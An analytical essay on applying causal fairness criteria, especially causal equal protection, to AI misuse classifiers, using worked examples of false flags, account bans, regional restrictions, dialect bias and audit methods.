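Consider a filter that wrongly flags 10% of harmless questions about computer security and 1% of other harmless requests. Security questions make up 20% of the harmless requests from one group and 5% of those from another group of equal size. The filter has no information about membership. If *s* is the share of security questions, the risk of a false flag is

10% × *s* + 1% × (1 − *s*) = 1% + 9% × *s*.

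The observed false positive rates are therefore 2.8% for the first group and 1.45% for the second, an observed gap of 1.35 percentage points.

Suppose first that membership causes the whole difference in topics. Hackers working for a foreign government might target an ethnic minority abroad, so its members often ask how to recognise spyware. Setting A=1 then gives a share of 20% and a false-flag risk of 2.8%, while setting A=0 gives 5% and 1.45%. The risks are unequal, so the filter violates causal equal protection.

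Now suppose that membership and topics are linked only by a shared cause. Perhaps many members live in a town where a security firm is the main employer, and people there ask about security whatever their ethnicity. Setting A changes nobody's town or job, so the share stays at the overall average of 12.5%. The risk is 1% + 9% × 12.5% = 2.125% under both settings, so the filter satisfies the principle.

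In most real cases, membership will probably account for part of the gap. For example, if setting A=1 gave a share of 16% and setting A=0 gave 9%, membership would account for a little under half of the observed gap.

| | Risk with A=1 | Risk with A=0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2.8% | 1.45% | 1.35 points |
| Set, if membership causes the difference in topics | 2.8% | 1.45% | 1.35 points |
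| Set, if the two only share a cause | 2.125% | 2.125% | none |
| Set, if both are partly true | 2.44% | 1.81% | 0.63 points |

The calculation treats the mix of harmless requests as the mix that would exist if every request were harmless. This approximation is safe when breaches are very rare, but it could fail badly in a case like the anonymising network.

The causal gap can also be larger than the observed one. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire. It fires 5.8% of teachers whether their classes started the year at a low or a high level. But the neighbourhood of a school affects both the level of its classes and the firing decisions. Under an intervention that gave every teacher a low-level class, the risk of being fired would be 13%, compared with about 4.4%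 if every teacher had a high-level class. The system fires teachers with low-level classes in rich neighbourhoods at an especially high rate, but there are too few of them for the overall rates to show it.

### How the condition differs from other causal criteria

Several other criteria also use counterfactuals or interventions, and they give different results for the same filters. The table shows the results of some of them for the two versions of the security filter and for a third filter that makes no mistakes. In the third case, membership raises the share of breaching requests from 1% to 2%.

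| Criterion | Membership causes the topics | Shared cause only | Perfect filter, unequal breach rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification parity | violated | violated | satisfied |
| Counterfactual fairness | violated | satisfied | violated |
| Equal treatment with the topic held fixed | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Path-specific fairness | depends on the permitted paths | satisfied | depends on the permitted paths |
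| Counterfactual equalized odds | violated | violated | satisfied |
| Causal equal protection | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the closest of these. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues write it as E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X] in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). Among people with the same observed features X, the average decision D must stay the same if we change their protected characteristic to a′. The criterion does not hold fixed whether someone actually broke the rule. A perfect filter therefore violates it whenever belonging to a group leads some people to break the rule, because those people would not have been flagged if they had not belonged to the group. The 2023 abstract describes causal equal protection as "counterfactual fairness conditional on the target variable",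 and this conditioning removes the problem.

Another approach changes the protected characteristic and holds everything else fixed. Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, simulate a biased admissions committee and train a model on its decisions. The model gives a woman with a test score of 85 a 67% chance of admission and a man with the same score 84%. Their correction averages over the sexes and gives both 77%. It doesn't adjust for any effect of sex on the score, which they handle with a separate correction equivalent to counterfactual fairness. The security filter would pass a test that changed only the asker's ethnicity, since it treats a question about spyware the same way whoever asks it. But people who have to ask about spyware because of their ethnicity would still face a higher risk of false flags.

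Path-specific fairness lets a protected characteristic influence a decision along some causal paths but not others. In an example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, a college may decide that race can affect admission through academic preparation but not through access to entrance-test coaching. Someone has to list the permitted paths, and the operator of the security filter could argue that topic belongs on the list because security questions are more dangerous.

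Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) argue in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* that even along a permitted path, the characteristic should influence the prediction exactly as much as it influences the real outcome. If members' extra questions about spyware led to no extra breaches, permission to use the topic would not justify any extra flags.

Causal equal protection itself exempts paths that run through true status, so the operator doesn't have to list which paths are exempt. It applies whether or not a path began in injustice. Di Bello and colleagues imagine a group whose members earn less because their culture leads them to avoid the "rat race". No employer has discriminated against them, but an algorithm that treats low income as a sign of criminality would still expose the group's innocent members to a greater risk of error, which Di Bello and colleagues count as unfair. Under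 their principle, members of a group who ask about security because of a shared tradition of computing would have the same complaint as members who ask because hackers target them.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, do not offer a single test. They split the observed gap into three parts. The direct error rate measures what happens if only the group label that the classifier receives changes. The indirect error rate measures what happens if only the traits that membership influences change. The spurious error rate covers everything else, including shared causes. If *x*₀ is the comparison group and *x*₁ the disadvantaged one, their formula is

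ER(*x*₀→*x*₁) = ERᵈ(*x*₀→*x*₁) − ERⁱ(*x*₁→*x*₀) − ERˢ(*x*₁→*x*₀).

The last two terms have minus signs because they measure the change in the opposite direction, from *x*₁ back to *x*₀. In the security example, the direct term is zero. If membership causes the difference in topics, the indirect term is −1.35 points, and subtracting it gives the whole observed gap. If membership and topics only share a cause, the spurious term is −1.35 points and the indirect term is zero.

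Causal equal protection requires the combined effect of the direct and indirect paths to be zero and places no condition on the spurious part. Zhang and Bareinboim's figures may not exactly match those from the do-formula, because they measure the direct and indirect effects within one group's non-breaching members, whereas the do-formula averages over the whole population. Their method still helps an auditor, because it shows whether the classifier responds to group membership itself or to something that membership influences.

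Counterfactual equalized odds has a confusingly similar name but changes the decision instead of the protected characteristic. Nilforoshan and colleagues write it as D ⊥ A | Y(1), where Y(1) is the outcome that would follow a positive decision. Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, a college must admit the same share of every group, and likewise among those who would not graduate. This helps when the decision hides the outcome, as when a college never sees how a rejected applicant would have done. In a misuse setting, it could compare users who would do no harm if the service answered them. But the criterion still compares groups as they are, so the security filter fails it even when only the town explains the gap.

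Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that when a policy satisfies the common causal criteria, there is almost always an unconstrained policy that everyone whose preferences fall within a broad class would prefer. In their college example, the constrained policy would produce fewer graduates and a less diverse student body than the college could otherwise achieve. Causal equal protection is not one of the definitions they analyse, but its proponents anticipated costs of this kind. In 2023 they called the principle *pro tanto*, meaning that a violation counts against a decision but can be outweighed by other considerations, such as accuracy.

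### Influences that cancel on average

Because the formula adds up influences across a population, a filter can satisfy it while mistreating some members of a group and favouring others. Suppose members and non-members, as groups, each ask equal numbers of harmless medical and legal questions. The filter wrongly flags 2% of non-members' questions on either topic, but 4% of members' medical questions and none of their legal ones. The average risk is 2% for both groups. But a nurse in the group who asks medical questions faces twice the risk of a nurse outside it, and the lower risk for the group's lawyers doesn't make up for that.

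Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, would reject such a filter because they require a system to be fair to each applicant. Changing a sensitive characteristic must leave the actual outcome the same, not just its probability, when any inputs a regulator has approved are held fixed. Carey and Wu similarly object that statistical criteria protect only the "average" member of a marginalised group.

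Di Bello and colleagues' account of risk suggests a reply. They say risk, unlike an error rate, belongs to an individual. It is the probability of a wrongful decision given the best information reasonably available to the system's designers. They compare a biased court to one that tosses two differently weighted coins, one for each race. Suppose the filter's designers know, or could easily find out, that membership raises the rate of false flags on medical questions. Then the nurse's risk is 4% and would be 2% without the membership, so the filter violates the principle after all. An auditor should therefore apply the formula within groups such as nurses as well as to the whole population.

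However, Di Bello and colleagues warn against holding fixed any trait that group membership influences. For example, an algorithm might treat low income as a sign of criminality in a society where employers discriminate against a minority. If we compare only people with the same income, we miss the minority's disadvantage. Similarly, if group membership affects who becomes a nurse, comparing nurses only with other nurses may hide part of its influence.

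The alternative is to compare each person with their own counterfactual self. Makhlouf and colleagues describe one such criterion, individual equalized counterfactual odds, in which the real and the counterfactual person also share the same true status. But nobody can observe what would have happened to the counterfactual person, so an auditor would need strong assumptions to estimate it. Chockler and Halpern's requirement is even harder to meet. A single word associated with a group can move a request from just below the threshold to just above it, and this will probably happen somewhere in any classifier that reads ordinary language. Equal risk for the whole group, with further checks on the subgroups most likely to suffer, is a weaker requirement than either of these, but an operator could meet it.

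### Whether race can be a variable

The formula requires setting A to 1, but it is unclear what that means when A is race or sex. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that social facts such as a person's schooling, neighbourhood or income are part of what it is to belong to a race or sex in a given society, rather than effects of it. If they are right, we cannot change someone's race while leaving the rest of the graph as it was, and an arrow from race to neighbourhood misrepresents how the two are related.

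One response is to change only what the decision-maker perceives. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers changed the name on a job application. An auditor could likewise change a name or dialect in a request and see whether the score changes. This intervention is clearly defined, but it detects only a classifier's reaction to signs of group membership. It would find nothing wrong with the security filter, because the members' extra risk comes from what they need to ask. Wang and colleagues choose a broader intervention, in which changing a person's sex means that the person was born a different sex. That includes the effects of a whole life, but it requires much speculation about how that life would have gone.

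Di Bello and colleagues offer a third response, which they describe as only a sketch. Membership need not be a node in the graph. It can show up in how strongly the other nodes influence one another. If α is the strength of such an influence, and *x* and *x*′ are its values for two groups, the condition becomes

P_do[α=*x*](C=1 | do[Y=0]) = P_do[α=*x*′](C=1 | do[Y=0]).

The security example fits this form. Suppose a quarter of everyone's requests concern their online accounts, and the proportion of these that are security questions, α, is 80% in the group that hackers target and 20% in the other group. Security questions then make up 25% × 80% = 20% of the first group's requests and 25% × 20% = 5% of the second's, as before. Setting α to 80% gives a risk of 2.8% and setting it to 20% gives 1.45%, so the filter violates the reformulated condition even though no arrow starts from ethnicity.

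The paper's own illustration works less well. In its graph, Y ← E → C, group membership determines the strength of the arrow from E to Y. But do[Y=0] deletes that arrow, so the two sides of the equation are equal for any value of α and no decision rule could violate the condition. The condition can detect unfairness only if α belongs to an influence that reaches the decision without passing through true status, as in the security example.

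The sketch also leaves open which differences in strength should be attributed to group membership. In the town with the security firm, members' requests may also be about security more often because the firm is a local employer. An auditor who replaced the members' value of α with that of other users would attribute the firm's influence to ethnicity. To avoid this, the auditor would have to compare members and non-members who live in the same town. That would still require judging which circumstances are part of belonging to the group and which only happen to accompany it.

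## What counts as an error, and what evidence a filter may use

Causal equal protection holds true status fixed. In a trial, that status is guilt, which the criminal law defines. For a misuse classifier, someone has to decide what takes the place of guilt, and that choice can determine whether a filter counts as fair.

### From the courtroom to the filter

In the comparison, the user is the defendant, a breach is guilt, the text and account signals are the evidence, and the flag is the verdict. The comparison is easy to make because Di Bello and colleagues treat a trial as a black box that sorts defendants into two groups. They admit that this idealises a real trial, but it describes a classifier quite literally.

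The reasons for equalising risk apply less neatly to AI companies. Di Bello and O'Neil appealed to equality before the law, which the state owes to defendants. A company does not owe that to its customers, who can often use a competitor's model instead. The later paper gives a broader reason, that people who design decision systems should consider the surrounding society because these systems have lasting effects on people's lives. That applies to companies too, but how strongly depends on the penalty. Losing an account that holds years of work could have a lasting effect, while getting one answer from a weaker model usually wouldn't.

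Banned users also get no hearing before the decision, whereas a defendant can challenge the evidence before the verdict. They can only appeal afterwards, by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of that year. The low number of appeals doesn't prove that the other bans were right, since some innocent people give up. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards mistakenly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. Employees lost access to data and daily workflows without a clear explanation, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident monitor.

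Users get no hearing before an automatic flag, which strengthens the case for equal risk. A juror who listens to an innocent defendant may learn why a piece of evidence is misleading in that case. Since nobody hears the user's explanation before the flag, the designers have to correct for misleading evidence in advance.

The number of decisions also matters, because a classifier may screen the same person thousands of times, while most people never stand trial. Suppose an operator suspends any account that collects at least three flags in 100 requests. If harmless requests have a 2% risk of a flag in one group and a 1% risk in another, and the errors are independent, the operator will suspend about 32% of innocent users in the first group and 8% in the second. The first group's risk of a flag is twice as high, but its risk of suspension is four times as high. OpenAI does not publish its thresholds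 for suspension.

On the other hand, high volume makes unequal risks easier to find and correct. An operator can test a classifier on millions of requests and adjust its scores, which no court could do with juries. And if the classifier screens every request, there is no equivalent of a biased prosecutor who brings weak cases against one group.

The most serious difference is that the company writes the rule it enforces. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in August 2026, it changed both what its classifier blocked and which blocks counted as mistakes. A company could therefore widen its rule to cover everything its classifier flags. It would then have no false positives and would pass the test for them, even though it treated its users exactly as before.

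### Three definitions of a breach

True status could mean at least three things: that the request breaches the written rule, that the user intends harm, or that the answer would enable harm.

A virologist at a vaccine laboratory might ask Fable 5 how a certain gene helps a virus escape the immune system. Anthropic treats virology as dual-use, meaning the knowledge could serve good or harmful purposes, and the system would send the question to a weaker model. Under the written rule, that block is correct. If true status means harmful intent, the block is an error, because the virologist only wants to make a vaccine. Under the third definition, whether it is an error depends on what the virologist already knows and who will use the laboratory's results.

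Anthropic's use of "false positive" is closest to the first definition. It applies the term to requests inside its safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) does the same for cybersecurity. A student whose biology question falls in the margin therefore counts as a false positive, but the virologist does not.

Someone can also enable harm without intending it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on threats the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science, even though their work could help to produce a weapon.

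| Invented request | Breaches the written rule | User intends harm | Answer would enable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vaccine researcher asks about a safeguarded virus | yes | no | probably not |
| A scientist who doesn't know that a weapons programme pays for the work asks the same | yes | no | yes |
| A would-be poisoner asks when the post office closes | no | yes | barely |
| A chemist redesigns a toxin as a painkiller, outside the scope of the rule | no | no | possibly |

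Whether a filter satisfies causal equal protection can depend on how an error is defined. Suppose schools in some country steer girls towards biology and boys towards physics, so that 8% of women's requests and 4% of men's concern virology. Nobody intends harm, and the filter blocks all virology and nothing else. If true status is defined by the written rule, every block is correct and no one risks a false flag. If it is defined by intent, every block is an error, and women face twice the risk that men do. Sex affects that risk through schooling, not through intent, so the filter violates causal equal protection.

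The first definition also requires Y to stand for the kind of help the user is asking for, and T, the text, for the words they choose. The graph is then Y → T → C, the text counts as diagnostic evidence, and setting Y=0 means that everyone asks for permitted help. If Y were instead a label attached to the finished text, the arrows would run T → Y and T → C, as they do for predictive evidence. Setting Y=0 would change the label but not the text or the flag, so even a perfect filter would count as unfair to any group whose membership led people to send more forbidden requests.

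The written rule alone is not enough to decide what counts as an error. A law banning a minority's religious dress would be unjust even if courts enforced it with perfect accuracy and convicted only people who had broken it. Intent is closer to criminal guilt, but Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify it in highly technical dual-use areas. It is also hard to establish whether an answer would enable harm, because that depends on what people do later.

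A sensible approach is to match the definition of an error to the penalty. A fallback withholds an answer because of what someone could do with it, so the natural test is whether the answer would enable harm, whatever the user's intent. A permanent ban for misuse treats the user as a wrongdoer, so it should require at least a knowing breach. Auditors can use the written rule for routine counts, because they can label requests against it. They should then ask independent experts to label a sample by whether the answers would enable harm. If a group's disadvantage appears only in the experts' count, the problem is probably in the rule rather than the classifier.

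### The writer's group and the group written about

A filter can have a higher rate of false flags for texts about a group or for texts by its members. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages that mention Islam and 1% of other harmless messages. Muslims mention Islam in 30% of their harmless messages, and other people in 5%. The risk of a false flag per harmless message is then 2.2% for Muslims and 1.2% for others. If being Muslim explains the difference in topics, the filter violates causal equal protection. But an auditor who compared only topics would find a gap of 4 percentage points and overstate the gap between Muslims and other users, which is 1 point.

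The principle protects the person the system classifies, in this case the writer. Suppose a historian of Islam who is not Muslim mentions the religion in every message. The historian's risk of a false flag is 5%, more than twice that of the average Muslim user. A Muslim doing the same job would also face a 5% risk, so the historian can complain about how the system treats the topic, but not about facing a higher risk because of their own religion.

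A filter that misses abuse may also protect some targets less than others. Suppose it catches 90% of abusive messages about one ethnic group and 60% of those about another. Members of the second group will receive more abuse. The filter can still satisfy the principle's condition for breaching requests if all groups of writers abuse both targets in the same proportions, because that condition compares the risks that abusive writers from different groups face. A court that readily acquitted people who attacked a minority would wrong the minority in a similar way, even if every group of defendants had the same chance of acquittal.

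An operator therefore has to measure missed abuse by target as well. Reducing it may conflict with fairness to writers. If the operator lowers the threshold for messages that mention the second group, the filter will catch more abuse, but it will also flag more harmless messages about that group, many of them probably written by its own members.

### When the speaker changes the meaning

Members of some groups use a slur among themselves as a friendly or defiant name, but the same word from an outsider may be abuse. Depending on how the company words its rule, the speaker's identity may affect whether a message actually violates it.

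Suppose the rule forbids using the word to demean people. The sender's identity is then evidence of whether a message breaks the rule, but it doesn't settle the question, because members can also use the word to demean one another. Members might use the word in 10% of their harmless messages, and outsiders in 0.1% of theirs, mostly in quotations. A filter that flagged every occurrence would then give members' harmless messages a hundred times the risk of a false flag.

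Another company might forbid outsiders to use the word at all, however kindly they mean it. Membership is then part of the definition of a breach. A friendly message in which a member uses the word is harmless, but the same message from an outsider is a breach. To hold true status fixed, we have to imagine the outsider sending a different message, without the word. An auditor can still compare the risk of a false flag across all the harmless messages that each group would send. But the auditor should not swap the names on identical friendly messages that use the word and expect identical scores, since the rule allows them from members and forbids them from outsiders.

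A filter that uses only the words of a message cannot classify all these cases correctly. Suppose 1,000 identical messages contain the slur, of which members sent 900 in friendship and outsiders sent 100 as abuse. Flagging them all would wrongly flag 900 messages, all from members, while flagging none would miss 100 cases of abuse. The rest of the conversation may help distinguish the abusive messages from the friendly ones. If it doesn't, the operator needs information about the speaker.

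Under the second rule about slurs, nobody can say whether a breach occurred without knowing who spoke. This may be a stronger reason to use a protected characteristic openly than the one Di Bello and colleagues give. In their eyewitness case, race helps a court decide how much weight to give the evidence. But outsiders can pretend to be members, and members may disagree about whether anyone should use the word, so a company that adopts the second rule takes a side.

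### Sorting a filter's inputs

Group membership often affects diagnostic evidence through dialect. The text of a request is diagnostic of harm, but its wording also depends on the user's background. If speakers of a dialect use a violent-sounding phrase as praise, a classifier trained mostly on the standard language may give their harmless messages higher scores. The influence runs from group to dialect to text to flag without passing through true status. Unless something else offsets this influence, the filter violates causal equal protection.

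Di Bello and colleagues describe another kind of distortion, which would arise if some witnesses always told the truth but were willing to testify only against Black people. Their testimony would be reliable, but courts could rarely obtain it against guilty white defendants, who would escape conviction more often. On a platform that relies on user reports, people who truthfully report only one group's breaches would have the same effect. It would show up mainly in the false negative rates, so an auditor who checked only false positives could miss it.

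Neither distortion justifies ignoring the text. Di Bello and colleagues would keep eyewitness evidence but adjust its weight according to the defendant's race when race affects how often innocent people face such evidence. A filter could likewise give a misleading phrase less weight when it appears in the dialect.

Account signals are different because they exist before the request and are usually predictive. As with the gene variant linked to violence, the operator has to ask whether a protected characteristic influences who has each signal.

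Country of residence usually fails this test for national origin, because most people stay in the country where they were born. A classifier that treats residence in a country as suspicious therefore raises the risk for innocent people from that country. The same signal may pass the test for religion, as in the earlier example of a suspect country, so an auditor can't approve or reject a signal without saying which characteristic is at issue.

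It is less clear whether a filter may use a person's employer as evidence. OpenAI asks applicants to its trusted-access programme for biology to show who they are, which organisation they belong to, and that their research fits its mission. These details are useful for judging a request. But if discrimination keeps members of some group out of recognised laboratories, the filter will block them more often than others with equally good purposes. If no protected characteristic affects who works where, the principle gives no reason to object, although an independent researcher might still find the condition unfair.

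Account age is often more neutral, but if a company opened its service in a country last month, every account from that country is new. A filter that treats new accounts as riskier would then flag people from there more readily for a while. The operator could avoid this by counting age from the date the service became available there.

Verified status lowers the risk of a false flag for people who can get it. Anthropic's identity check accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not temporary paper documents, which may be all a refugee has. If verified users face looser checks, national origin can raise a person's risk of a false flag by affecting which documents they hold. Accepting other proof of identity would reduce this effect while keeping verification.

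An account's earlier flags resemble a defendant's earlier crimes. Di Bello and colleagues begin their paper with a trial for sexual battery in which the prosecution wants to mention the defendant's similar past acts. Such a history can be predictive, but some of an account's earlier flags will have been mistakes. If a classifier has wrongly flagged speakers of one dialect for months, their account histories will look worse, and a system that relies on those histories will repeat the error. When the penalty is serious, the history should at least exclude unconfirmed flags.

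In one of Anthropic's cases, by contrast, investigators matched an account to known offenders because it logged in through relay servers that it shared with a group of accounts the company had already banned. Di Bello and colleagues would allow this match because, like the footprint, the shared servers became incriminating only after somebody had linked them to a particular breach.

The doubt about the shoe-size example also applies here, since innocent people can share the identifying trait. In the relay case, the account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so evidence against its operator was not evidence against all of them. A payment card or device usually points to far fewer people than a shared network does. A match should carry less weight when many innocent users have the same trait, especially if they mostly belong to one protected group.

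A trait that helps match accounts to a known offender can also become a profile if a classifier applies it to everyone. One operator in a Russian espionage campaign described by Anthropic spoke Russian and used the name "JackPoterz". Investigators looking for that person's other accounts could reasonably treat Russian as an identifying trait. But a classifier that raised the cybersecurity score of every Russian speaker would expose many innocent people to a higher risk of false flags. The classifier's operator can check for this by asking whether the trait would count against a user even if no one had discovered the earlier breach.

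### National origin as the hard case

Nationality can affect who gets flagged even if the operator never records it. In December 2018 the workplace messaging company Slack updated the system it used to comply with American sanctions and mistakenly closed some accounts. Fox Business, in *Slack*, reported complaints from users in Canada and Belgium who said they had only visited Iran. In *An apology and an update* (2018), Slack denied blocking anyone because of nationality or ethnicity. But Canadians with Iranian parents are more likely than other Canadians to visit Iran. If an earlier connection from Iran could close an account, their origin raised their risk of losing one by mistake, even though the system had no information about their origin.

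Slack decided to block connections from certain countries instead of banning people. Engadget's *Slack apologizes for 'mistakenly' banning people who had visited Iran* (2018) explains that travellers would be able to log in again once they had left. Access would depend on where someone was connecting from at the time, so a family visit the previous summer would no longer count against them.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled from jurisdictions it does not serve, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The bar covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. Anthropic argues that governments could compel such companies to share data or assist intelligence services, whatever their employees want, so the rule doesn't accuse individual employees of anything. A Chinese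 engineer in Berlin could lose access at a Chinese-owned firm but keep it at a German-owned one, although national origin may well influence which firm hires them.

The US government briefly made nationality itself the criterion for access. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

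Under that order, blocking a foreign national was not an error, but blocking an American was. If Anthropic had guessed nationality from names or languages, it would probably have blocked naturalised Americans more often than native-born Americans. Both groups had the same true status, so this would have violated causal equal protection. Anthropic satisfied the principle by suspending everyone, which gave all Americans the same 100% risk of a wrongful block but made every American user worse off.

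The September 2026 threat report contains harder cases, including five investigations into biological research in which people had evaded Anthropic's regional limits. In the first, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The investigators then noticed that the work was planned for a military research institute, which made them more suspicious. They looked further and banned the accounts.

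These two steps call for different judgements. The classifier would presumably have blocked the same application from a researcher in Ohio with no special access. The later suspicion rested partly on an affiliation with a foreign military institute. National origin strongly influences who works at such an institute, so the affiliation is predictive evidence, even though it helped the investigators interpret a worrying text.

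In the last two cases, researchers designed or redesigned toxins, and the biology classifier blocked little of their work. Anthropic had built the classifier mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, but these compounds were new and could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional policy. The report describes the people in all five cases as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

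Whether national origin influenced the toxin researchers' bans apart from true status depends on what counts as a breach. If the breach is using Claude from an unsupported region, the bans were correct, and national origin affected them only through true status, by affecting where the researchers worked. If the breach is biological misuse under the classifier's rule, much of the work was not a breach, and a researcher in a supported country could have sent the same requests without breaking the regional policy. The researchers' location then made the difference, and because national origin influences location, it influenced the bans apart from true status. The same is true if a breach requires harmful intent and the researchers had none.

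Enablement is more difficult. Anthropic points out that both toxin projects belonged to state research programmes and that, in one case, international assessments had raised concerns about work on that class of toxins in that location. If weapons programmes are more likely to use results from a place, location is some evidence of how dangerous an answer would be. But the statistic about Hmong people and opium was informative too, and many innocent people may bear the extra risk here. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

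A regional ban is therefore easier to defend as a rule about whom the company serves than as a finding of misuse. The company may have legal or security reasons for such a rule, which need their own defence. The rule should not affect how the company judges the people it does serve. For example, a chemist born in an unsupported country may now work for a German company in Leipzig. Neither birthplace nor native language should raise the misuse score of the chemist's question about toxins if a colleague could ask it freely.

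Anthropic expects safe access to such research to require "account and institutional signals". Affiliation with a named laboratory that has a documented weapons programme would be a much more precise signal than a country, and would cast suspicion on fewer innocent scientists. Even then, the laboratory's ordinary researchers would face an extra risk of being wrongly flagged, partly because of where they were born, and Anthropic would have to show that the danger justified that extra risk.

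## Measuring whether group membership raises the risk of a false flag

An auditor could test whether native language affects the score of the chemist in Leipzig by sending the classifier the same question about toxins twice, once in the chemist's own English and once in a native speaker's. This paired test keeps the meaning of the request fixed and changes only a sign of group membership. Such tests give clear evidence, but they cover only part of what causal equal protection requires, because the chemist's background may also influence which questions the chemist needs to ask and what the account's history looks like.

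An auditor with access to a service's logs can instead calculate the observed gap between two groups' error rates. This gap includes the effects of topic and history, but also differences that membership did not cause. The causal gap includes only the direct effect of membership. Paired tests usually measure too little of that effect, and raw logs mix it with other differences.

### What a paired test captures

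Let A be group membership, D dialect, Q topic, T the text, H the account's history and C the flag. Membership can then raise the risk of a flag on a harmless request along several paths:

A → D → T → C, A → Q → T → C, and A → H → C.

Rewriting a message in another dialect tests the path through D. Both versions have the same topic and usually come from the same test account, so the paths through Q and H remain untested.

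An invented example shows how much this can leave out. A classifier flags 1% of harmless everyday questions and 5% of harmless security questions when they are written in standard English. It flags the same questions one and a half times as often when they are written in a certain dialect. Only members of one group use this dialect, and they write half of their questions on each topic in it. Security questions make up 20% of members' harmless questions and 5% of other people's. Group membership causes the differences in both dialect and topic.

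Non-members face a 1.2% risk of a false flag. Members face a 1.8% risk when they write in standard English and 2.7% when they write in dialect. Their average risk is 2.25%, so the causal gap is 1.05 percentage points. If an auditor translates the members' dialect questions into standard English, the rate for those questions falls from 2.7% to 1.8%. Dialect therefore adds 0.45 points to members' average risk. The other 0.6 points come from topic, and the paired test doesn't detect them.

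The result also depends on whose messages the auditor translates. If the auditor translated non-members' questions into dialect, their false-flag rate would rise from 1.2% to 1.8%. This is a smaller increase than for members, because fewer of the non-members' questions concern security. To measure how much dialect raises members' risk of a false flag, the auditor should start from members' own messages.

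Good pairs are hard to make. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets that earlier researchers had assembled. Those researchers picked tweets that a statistical model attributed to African American English with 99.9% confidence, and online workers rewrote them in standard English. Language models rated the African American English versions worse on traits such as politeness and intelligence, and the difference was generally larger when the two versions appeared side by side. These ratings are not flags, but a system that ranks posts for human review also compares them with one another, so tests on single messages may understate its bias.

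Other designs cover more causal paths but give up some control. An auditor could compare messages that each group typically writes, which would include the effect of topic. The auditor could also have volunteers from each group ask for the same thing in their own words and from their own accounts, which would include the effect of account history.

| Comparison | Covers dialect | Covers topic | Covers account history | Excludes shared causes |
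|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same message in two dialects | yes | no | no | yes |
| Each group's typical messages, one test account | yes | yes | no | no |
| Same task, volunteers' own words and accounts | yes | no | yes | no |
| Logs, adjusted for shared causes | yes | yes | yes | only those measured |

### Estimating the gap from logs

To estimate the causal gap from the observed one, an auditor has to remove the influence of shared causes. In the earlier example of religion and country, the auditor can compare the religious groups within each country and average the differences, which gives the correct answer of zero.

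The auditor should not adjust for topic in this way if group membership influences what people ask about. So the auditor needs to know something about users' lives to decide which variables to adjust for.

Sometimes nobody knows enough to draw the causal graph, and the result should then be reported as a range. Without a graph, the causal gap for the earlier security filter could be anything from zero to the whole observed gap of 1.35 points. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) develops a method for calculating such ranges. The method lists the causal graphs that fit the data and drops those that contradict what experts know about the subject. For each remaining graph, it samples many possible sets of hidden causes that could have produced the records and reports the range of effects they imply.

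Applying the method to COMPAS showed that being African American had a positive spurious effect on the risk score. Spurious effects come from shared causes, and causal equal protection does not restrict them. If the range includes zero, the auditor cannot tell from the available records whether group membership raises the risk of a false flag. Measuring a likely shared cause, such as users' employers, may narrow the range.

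### Unknown groups and biased labels

Many services do not record their users' race or religion, so an auditor working from logs has to infer it, perhaps from names or dialect. Suppose two groups of equal size have false positive rates of 1% and 0.5%, and the auditor assigns 20% of each group's requests to the wrong group. The measured rates will be 0.9% and 0.6%, a gap of 0.3 percentage points instead of the true 0.5.

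Inferring membership can also exaggerate a gap. If the auditor recognises members by their dialect and the classifier reacts to dialect, the auditor will find the members whom the classifier flags most. Tweets chosen for near-certain dialect, like those Kondapally and colleagues used, may have this problem because they are less likely to include people who mix dialect with standard English. In a paired test, the auditor doesn't have to guess the sign of membership because they set it themselves. But to estimate the average risk for the whole group, they still need to know how many members use that sign in their writing and how often.

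Biased labels can completely hide a gap in false-flag rates between groups. Suppose a group sends 1,000 harmless messages in dialect and the classifier flags 40 of them. Annotators misread the dialect as the classifier did and label 30 of those 40 as real breaches. By their count, the classifier wrongly flagged 10 of 970 harmless messages, or about 1%, although the true rate is 4%. If the classifier also flags 1% of harmless messages in standard English, the audit will show no difference.

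In 2019 Maarten Sap and co-authors found that surface markers of African American English correlated more strongly with hate-speech labels than markers of "White-Aligned" English did (cited in Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, *Lost in Moderation*, 2025). A classifier trained on such labels learns the annotators' mistake, and an audit based on the same labels will miss it.

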